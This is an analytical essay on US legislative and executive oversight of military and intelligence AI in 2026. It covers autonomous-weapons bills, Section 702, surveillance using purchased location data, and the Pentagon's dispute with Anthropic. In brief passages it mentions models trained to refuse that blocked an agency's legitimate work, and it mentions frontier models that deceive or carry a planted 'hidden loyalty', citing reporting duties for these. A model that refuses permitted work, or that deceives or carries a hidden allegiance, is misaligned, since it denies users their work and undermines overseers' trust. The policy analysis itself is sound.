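
The text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also put the senior review of autonomous weapons into law.

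Under the current directive, the Army could get approval for the imaginary drone that hunts tanks in a valley after losing radio contact, if the drone reliably stopped when its hour ran out. On a strict reading of the Senate text, the Army could not use it at all, because nobody could supervise it or take control after launch. The Pentagon's lawyers would probably reply that the soldier supervises the drone by choosing the valley and the time limit. That argument would have some support, because the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

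The records would help investigators after something went wrong. If a drone hit a school bus, they could see what it had mistaken the bus for. If a general used drones against a legislature, the records might show which targets the general had entered, but only if investigators could get hold of them.

The framework would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut that office's budget by two thirds, and its staff has already shrunk by about half.

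A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they usually happen more often than disasters, and engineers can learn from them before anyone dies.

### What the framework leaves out

The framework would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would make part of the Pentagon's existing policy permanent. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

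The Senate ban is narrower than that promise. AI could still choose the targets, or produce the warning to the president that enemy missiles were on their way. If that warning was wrong, a person could decide to launch because of a machine's mistake.

The Arms Control Association also finds the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other proposals from Democratic senators. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about the concentration of power, because states already use AI for surveillance.

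### Gillibrand's bill

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, is the strictest of the Senate proposals whose details are clear. It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. It would also ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets, but not its use in early-warning systems.

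The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve other autonomous weapons. It would have to explain why a weapon that leaves the choice of target to a person could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution, which the President must normally sign. Senators could not filibuster the resolution. Approval would expire after three years.

This comes closer than the committee's framework to requiring many people's agreement before a government can automate its army. But although the bill requires the resolution to name the weapon, the wording it prescribes gives only the date of the Pentagon's request. The details of that request would be in a classified annex, so voters might not learn what their representatives had approved.

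The bill also covers software that recommends targets, such as Maven, which the weapons directive seems to leave out. A senior official would have to approve such software in writing, and the Pentagon would normally tell the armed services committees about it 15 days before its first use. In extraordinary circumstances, it could tell them up to 48 hours afterwards.

At home, the Pentagon could not use AI to track citizens or permanent residents, map their contacts, give them risk scores or keep files on them. There would be exceptions for cyber defence, for specific and credible threats to the military, and for people who consent. The Pentagon also could not use AI on bought or leaked data mainly to get around existing privacy protections. These limits would apply only to the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, and not to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

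Companies that supply frontier models would have to report tampering with a model's training data within 72 hours, and dangerous behaviour such as deception within a week. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the committees. An executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in a model would not report it, but if other staff discovered it, the company would have a contractual duty to report it.

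### The other bills

Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive. The directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets, while the bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them without further human involvement. Taken literally, that could include an ordinary homing missile, which engages a target the pilot has selected. The bill lists the judiciary and intelligence committees as relevant committees, along with the armed services committees, so more legislators would presumably learn about problems.

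Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wrote the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which sets requirements for human judgement in the use of force. The committee adopted substantial parts of it, but based its framework mostly on a bill that the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. Elissa Slotkin offered a separate proposal.

In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon to identify the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. For five years, someone would also have to check every target against a source that did not come entirely from AI. The imaginary drone would fail this test if it found tanks by itself after losing contact. But the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" before lethal use, and because of the "or", fairly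 loose oversight might be enough.

| Proposal | Main approach | What it adds to the committee's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Bans most autonomous weapons unless Congress approves them | A ban on AI nuclear targeting; detailed surveillance limits |
| Schiff | Sets design and safety duties and holds individuals accountable | A much broader definition of autonomous weapons |
| Slotkin | Sets limits on military AI | More specific protection against domestic surveillance |
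| Kelly and Subramanyam | Requires human judgement in the use of force | Fairly little, because the committee adopted much of it |
| Beyer | Identifies a responsible person for each use of force | A check of each target against a source other than AI |

### The House version

The House NDAA would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. It would cover everything from development and purchasing to use, so both a flaw in an office chatbot and a drone attack on the wrong vehicle would count.

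The House programme usefully includes repairs as well as records. The Senate's repository explicitly includes near misses, which a programme about "incidents" might overlook. The two would work well together, but an incident programme does not limit what the Pentagon may build, and Congress will get little use from its findings unless the law also requires the Pentagon to share them.

### Where the NDAA stood in early December

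The House passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the floor record in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, July 22nd, 2026*. Only six Democrats voted for it and seven Republicans against. Press reports of the result differ, and MeriTalk gave it as 219 to 206.

The Senate never voted on its own version. The committee had approved it 18 to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to the AI rules.

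Staff from the two committees started working on a compromise in September anyway. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* column reported just after Thanksgiving that the committee leaders were still finalising it. Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine* article. No final text seems to have been public by early December, so none of the AI provisions had yet been adopted or dropped.

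There are some hopeful signs for them. In an article on Legal 500, the law firm Holland & Knight expected Congress to pass an NDAA after removing or changing partisan House provisions, and an incident programme is hardly partisan. Neither Holland & Knight nor Greenberg Traurig listed the Senate's AI framework among the main disputes. But negotiators can drop a minor provision without explaining why. The President might also refuse to sign the compromise. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA in his first term, and Congress overrode him.

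If there is no law by 3 January, both bills expire and the new Congress starts again. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the framework, is in line to chair the Senate committee. A delay might therefore produce stronger AI rules, though the Pentagon would operate under the old ones in the meantime.

### Information, secrecy and party loyalty

The Pentagon would supply the data for both incident systems, and a unit that reports its own mistakes may hurt its chances of getting more money. Congress can ask companies for information instead, but that has become harder. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in late 2026 the President directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests. An engineer worried about an AI weapon may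 be less willing to talk to a committee if the President's staff will hear about it.

Secrecy makes it harder for legislators to act on what they know. A member who reads about a dangerous programme in a classified annex generally can't discuss it with voters, outside experts or even most colleagues. The member can still try to cut its funding, but may have to persuade others without telling them what the programme does.

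Legislators also tend to be less strict with a president from their own party. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and wants to restore a subcommittee for investigations. Military AI will probably get closer scrutiny from January, but his plans are weak evidence of how Democrats would treat a Democratic president.

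But party loyalty has limits. The Republican majority on the Senate committee put AI rules written by Democrats into its own bill. Joni Ernst, also a Republican, pressed Michael about the outdated weapons directive, but she is leaving the Senate.

### Would detailed laws age badly?

The main argument against putting these rules into law is that the technology will change faster than Congress can amend them. The Pentagon can revise a directive by itself, whereas changing a law requires the approval of both chambers and usually the President. A rule that fits today's weapons might stop the military from using a better weapon while a rival without an independent legislature adopts it.

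Gillibrand's list of exceptions shows how this could happen. The current directive exempts supervised guns that protect uncrewed boats from drones, but her exemption covers only vessels with people aboard. The Pentagon wants to buy many uncrewed boats, and Congress might have to pass a joint resolution before one could automatically shoot down a drone. Her exception for defending a particular area might not cover a missile shield for the whole country. Beyer's bill avoids this by exempting US missile defence.

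Gillibrand's approval process could also be slow. A supporter would have 30 days to introduce the resolution, and the committee could then hold it for another 20 days before the full Senate could take it up. That delay is acceptable for a weapon that took years to develop, but not for a defence that troops need urgently. Unlike the directive, her bill has no emergency waiver for such weapons.

Congress can correct outdated rules in the next NDAA, although the 2026 deadlock shows it can't always do so quickly. Expiry dates also help, such as the three-year limit on Gillibrand's approvals and the five-year limit on Beyer's target checks.

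Rules about people should also last longer than rules about technology. A standard for testing image recognition may be obsolete in two years, but a rule about who must approve an attack does not depend on how the software works. Congress could leave most technical standards to the Pentagon and put the rules about people into law. Neither Gillibrand's bill nor the committee's framework, as the Arms Control Association describes it, limits how many autonomous weapons one person may command, though such a limit would probably stay useful longer than most of the other rules.

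## Who oversees AI in the intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency can use an AI system for years without anyone outside noticing, whereas an army that starts using a new weapon usually reveals it eventually. The people whose messages the agency reads may never find out.

These agencies have long collected more than their staff could read. In 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, said it "touched" 1.6% of internet traffic and selected about one part in 4,000 of that for review. AI removes much of this limit. Software can transcribe and translate phone calls, link records from separate databases and write summaries for analysts. It might find a terrorist plot in a recording that nobody had time to play. But the shortage of staff to read messages was also most people's best protection against government surveillance.

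### What an agency could do with bought location data

Suppose an agency buys the locations of 10 million phones from a data broker, a company that collects information from phone apps and sells it. The numbers here are invented. Each phone records its position every five minutes, so one day of data contains 2.9 billion positions. A person checking one per second, day and night, would need 91 years to check them all.

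Software can find where each phone is overnight, which is usually its owner's home. The broker's files contain no names, but property records can supply many. People's movements are also distinctive. De Montjoye and colleagues showed in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four rough times and places were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users.

The agency then draws a line on a map around a public square where people protested, and finds 20,000 phones inside it. It links the phones to their owners' employers and social media accounts, and a language model writes a page about each owner. An analyst who took two hours per person would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. At ten cents a page, the model would write all the pages for $2,000.

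If the software attaches the wrong name to 5% of the phones, the agency will have files on 1,000 people who may have been nowhere near the protest. Nobody is likely to check every file, because the agency used the software to avoid that work.

The agency could also use this data to find phones that had visited both a foreign missile factory and an embassy in Washington, and few people would object to that. An overseer could not tell from the purchase contract alone which search the agency intended to run, and would need a log of the searches.

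Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Intelligence agencies have argued that the decision does not apply to data anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search bought location data about Americans. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet use, but said it did not buy location data from phones it knew were in the United States.

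Five searches is a small number, but the count dates from before language models could write the profiles. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole. They argued that AI has made it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The House voted in 2024 to ban most government purchases of data from brokers, but the Senate never took up the bill.

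### Four overseers

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Recent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Secret budgets and most secret programmes | Funding, if Congress agrees | Working; the House committee gets a Democratic chair in January 2027 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Surveillance that needs its approval, and violations the government reports | That surveillance | Working; its current Section 702 approval runs to March 2027 |
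| Inspectors general | Most records inside their own agencies | Nothing directly | Weakened by mass dismissals in January 2025 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones | Nothing directly | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |

Congress created the two intelligence committees in the 1970s, after a Senate investigation found that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI had spied on Americans for decades. The law requires the President to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may tell only eight people, the leaders of both chambers and of both committees.

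A member of these committees can know that an official is misleading the public but be unable to say so. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting phone records but could not reveal it. The public learned of it three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

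The surveillance court consists of 11 federal judges and normally hears only the government's side, in secret. It can still refuse the government's requests. In 2011 it ruled part of the NSA's collection unconstitutional because it included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the NSA changed its methods. The court does not review data that agencies buy, so it would have no say over the search of the protesters' phones.

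Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside an agency and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can't cancel a programme, but they can make its problems hard to ignore. In 2019 the intelligence inspector general received a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The acting intelligence director withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and he fired the inspector general the following year.

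In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but she did not reinstate them. The President may appoint excellent replacements, but an inspector general who finds that an agency is using AI against the President's opponents now has good reason to expect dismissal.

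The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended that bulk collection a year later. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving it with one member. A judge ruled for two of them that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Without a quorum, the board can't open new investigations or issue findings of its own, so Congress lost an independent source of advice just as the agencies were adopting language models.

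### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has caused these overseers more trouble than any other law. Since 2008 it has let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without individual warrants. The surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures for up to a year, and the government then picks the targets itself, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Members of the intelligence committees say about 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing comes from this collection.

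Americans who write to a foreign target also end up in the database, and officials can search for them by name without a warrant. FBI staff have improperly searched for people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the 2021 Capitol riot, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Officials say they have since corrected their procedures, and that getting a warrant would be legally unnecessary and too slow.

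Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. It was the first time since 2008 that Congress had missed the deadline, as Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. Talks on a renewal stopped after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Nearly all House Democrats and 19 Republicans then voted down a short extension.

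The collection continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets an existing approval remain in force until it expires, which in this case is 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might refuse to cooperate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

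An expiry date is supposed to force the executive branch to ask Congress for permission again. In this case it gave legislators some influence over who ran the agencies, but the court's approval let the government wait nine months for Congress's answer.

The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Wyden wants major reforms first. Himes will chair the House committee from January and has promised "aggressive" oversight. He expects a "very different" law if Congress waits, which privacy groups see as a good reason to wait.

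Warner thinks a renewal of Section 702 can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The obvious candidate is the package that may combine the NDAA with government funding. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the package's text was still unpublished and under negotiation on 3 December. Adding the renewal to this package would spare members a separate vote on warrants.

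### When does AI make a search?

The rules for searching Americans' messages depend on counting the searches. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for Americans' messages fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. FBI Director Kash Patel has claimed that over 99% of the searches follow the rules.

These figures may leave some searches out. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a surveillance court ruling from earlier in 2026. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using software filters to narrow broad searches to particular people, including Americans, without logging this as a search. An auditor who checks only logged searches would miss this filtering. The ruling is secret and the account comes from a critic, so it is hard to judge how often this happened or whether anyone meant to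 avoid the rules.

AI could make such gaps much wider. The law defines a query as using search terms to retrieve communications. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign official discussed last month, the summary may include a paragraph about an American journalist who interviewed him. The analyst has then learned what she wrote without typing her name, and so arguably without making a query about her.

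Congress could close this gap in the renewal by requiring agencies to log every AI output that singles out an American. An inspector general could then use other software to search the logs for suspicious patterns. AI could make oversight cheaper too, if the overseers have their own tools and enough staff to use them.

### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

Much of this happens under rules that presidents write for their own agencies, rather than under statutes. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, a copy of which is in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). He wanted the agencies to adopt AI quickly, partly because he feared that the United States would lose ground to its rivals, but he warned that misuse of AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and undermine democracy.

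A separate framework contained the detailed rules. It prohibited certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It listed other uses as "high-impact", including some that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Agencies had to test these systems, assess their risks and keep a yearly inventory of them.

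Some of the framework's bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, which was already prohibited, and officials could waive some of the safeguards. The executive branch was also responsible for monitoring its own compliance. But the lists gave an inspector general or a committee something definite to check. Under the framework, an analyst building the files on 20,000 protesters would have had to explain why the search was not simply tracking people for protesting.

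### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", less than 20 months after Biden signed it. The new text is the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Matter | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A specific list | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
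| Risky uses | A list with minimum safeguards | No list; a governance policy due within 90 days |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary tests through a civilian institute, plus classified tests | Tests by the security agencies, backed by contract terms |
| Who answers for compliance | Agency heads, with AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Secret part | A classified annex | A new classified annex, due within 90 days |

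Trump argued that earlier administrations had burdened the agencies with "undue bureaucracy" and left them dependent on single suppliers, while rivals used AI with little concern for oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as giving soldiers and intelligence staff the best systems while keeping clear lines of accountability. The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, because an analyst who must wait six months for permission to use a translation tool may miss a warning it would have caught. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, also welcomed the updated policies and the plans to bring in more technical talent.

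The memorandum also orders the agencies to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models. There is a strong case for this, because the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the agencies had failed to share what they knew. But separate databases keep any one official from seeing everything. An exchange that lets analysts connect clues would also let an analyst who wanted to abuse it connect a citizen's travel records with her messages.

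The governance policy, due on 3 September, matters more than the memorandum's general promises. The White House budget office and a committee that sets rules for secret computer systems were to write it and include reporting requirements. Trump wanted it to follow the rules for civilian agencies where "appropriate". Those rules still list high-impact uses of AI and require agencies to test the systems before using them. A policy that copied the rules closely would restore a good part of what he had cancelled, but the word "appropriate" allows the drafters to copy very little.

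The public can't tell which rules moved into the classified annex, whose stated purpose is "to address sensitive national security issues". Biden's memorandum had a classified annex too, but unlike this one, it came with a detailed set of published limits.

### Accountability through the chain of command

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected most to the loss of the framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it said agencies now have little guidance on how to protect people's rights. It also criticized the promise to respect the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum can't remove those protections, but the people writing an agency's internal rules might follow the narrower wording.

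Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, two former officials now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were less critical. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both approve of holding human commanders and officials responsible. Horowitz, who helped run the Pentagon's weapons policy under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" between the two memorandums. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out its own policy, and points out that accountability only works if the people enforcing it respect other institutions.

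Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, asks who gets to decide what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance: an AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. The question came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and led to the memorandum's rules on suppliers' contracts. He wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law.

Congress should do that, and it should say what the ban covers. Responsibility that runs up the chain of command is useful when a junior analyst looks up an ex-girlfriend, but much less so when the order comes from the top, because everyone in the chain answers to the person who gave it. The President's lawyers can also declare a search lawful in a secret opinion. The search of 20,000 protesters might then comply with NSPM-11, and nobody outside would know there was anything to challenge.

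### Total Information Awareness

Even a law may not stop a surveillance programme completely. Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness in 2003 but made an exception for some of its tools.

John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran the programme. He wanted software that could find terrorists by the patterns they left in everyday records. He had been convicted of deceiving Congress over secret arms sales to Iran, and although the conviction was overturned, this history made him a poor choice to reassure people about their privacy.

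Software that searches a whole population for terrorists can flag far more innocent people than terrorists, even when it is highly accurate. If 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people and the software classifies 99% of each group correctly, it finds 990 terrorists and wrongly flags about three million other people. Better AI would reduce the false alarms, but it would have to be far better to make such a list of suspects useful. A government that wants to follow its opponents does not have this problem, because it already knows their names.

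The exception, detailed in a classified annex, covered "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence about terrorism. It allowed these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris, using documents and people familiar with the move as sources, traced parts of the project to the NSA and reported the new names of two of the most important parts. A prototype system for combining the tools became "Basketball", and software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks became "Topsail". When Wyden asked about the move at a public hearing that February, the intelligence director said he did not know. His deputy, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the move took place, offered to answer in closed session.

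The public text of the law shows that Congress let some of the work survive. Harris's account of where it went is detailed and fits the exception, though the government never fully confirmed it. The legislators who wrote the annex had approved the remaining work, so the agencies did not simply defy Congress. Harris's report does not show that anyone used these tools to search Americans' private records. Snowden later revealed that the NSA had collected Americans' phone records in bulk, but it did so under a different programme.

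Most voters in 2003 probably thought Congress had ended the programme entirely. To end an AI surveillance programme today, a legislator would have to ban the practice under any name and in any agency, and make sure the secret annex doesn't allow it again.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Clayton in charge. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The previous head of White House AI policy, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist.

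Trump told the force to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Clayton leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

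Trump had said in September that he would model the new body on the Space Force, but the Space Force is a branch of the military that Congress created and funds. His announcement gave the new body no power to license models, fine companies or spend money. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than conventional regulation.

However, its members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate AI companies, Michael helps decide what technology the Pentagon develops, and Clayton manages the national intelligence budget. A company that disappoints the force may worry about how its members will treat it in those roles. There is no evidence that they have used their positions to retaliate, but they would not need new legal powers to do so.

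There are sensible reasons to involve the intelligence director, whose agencies know what foreign governments are doing with AI. He told CNBC that AI is a "national security issue" and rejected calls to pause its development, arguing that other countries would carry on (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). But *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he will also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Americans have traditionally kept spy agencies at a distance from domestic affairs, and the 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any internal security role.

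Clayton may be easier for Congress to question than a White House adviser who holds no other office. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director, and he regularly has to ask the intelligence committees for money and legal powers. Those committees could ask him which AI companies the force has met and whether it discussed access to their customers' data, though he might refuse to reveal his advice to the President.

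## Whether companies can limit what governments do with their AI

AI companies are outside the state, unlike Congress, the courts and the inspectors general, which are part of the state they are supposed to check. A government that can't train a frontier model itself needs a company to supply one. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security, and they were still in court in December.

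### How a supplier can restrict a buyer

The simplest way for a company to limit what a government does with its AI is to prohibit certain uses in the contract, or in a usage policy that customers accept when they buy access. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

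A supplier can sue a government that breaks its promise, but only if the supplier finds out. Secrecy might also defeat the lawsuit. In a 2011 case about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the US Supreme Court ruled that when military secrets make a contract dispute impossible to try, courts should generally leave both sides where they were when the suit began.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make chemical weapons. These refusals work even when the company isn't monitoring the model's use, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. National security customers normally get a separate version called Claude Gov.

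A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers and cut them off. It loses most of this power when a government runs a copy on its own classified network. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a copy of Claude Gov that the Pentagon has installed. It can train the next version differently, but the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

| Limit | Example | How a government can lawfully avoid it |
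|---|---|---|
| Contract term or usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans | Refuse to sign, or choose another supplier |
| Trained refusal | The model won't help to make a nerve agent | Demand a version without the refusal |
| Control over access | The company suspends an account | Demand a copy that runs on government computers |
| Control over updates | The company changes the next model | Test new versions and keep the old one if they fail |

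These methods need a willing supplier, but the US government can also try to use the Defense Production Act to force an unwilling one to cooperate. It is unclear whether that law could make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

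Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The imaginary agency that bought phone locations and built files on 20,000 protesters, for example, might not have broken any law. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. In the sort of use at issue, Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met and launch the strike. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

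Pentagon officials thought that the law should be the only limit, and they objected mainly to a company having any say. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In February, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice.

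Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles could not work that way. The offer also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument that its model is unreliable, because a phone call would not make the model more reliable.

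Michael described the restrictions more broadly in November 2026, when he told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The August judgment, however, describes only two uses that Anthropic refused to permit. The military also used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, so the terms evidently allowed a lot of military work.

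### From ultimatum to designation

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it cooperate. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

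Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that AI could not handle some uses safely and reliably.

The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

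Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, a label officials normally use for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws that send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

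| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
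| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that this was possible and eventually stopped relying on the claim. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but said it could not use a security law to punish a critic.

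According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them. This worry is legitimate and resembles the fear of hidden loyalties. But it applies equally to companies that accept all of the Pentagon's terms, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader law. That law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority decided that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, even with good intentions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the test under this reading is what a supplier does to a product, regardless of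 its reason.

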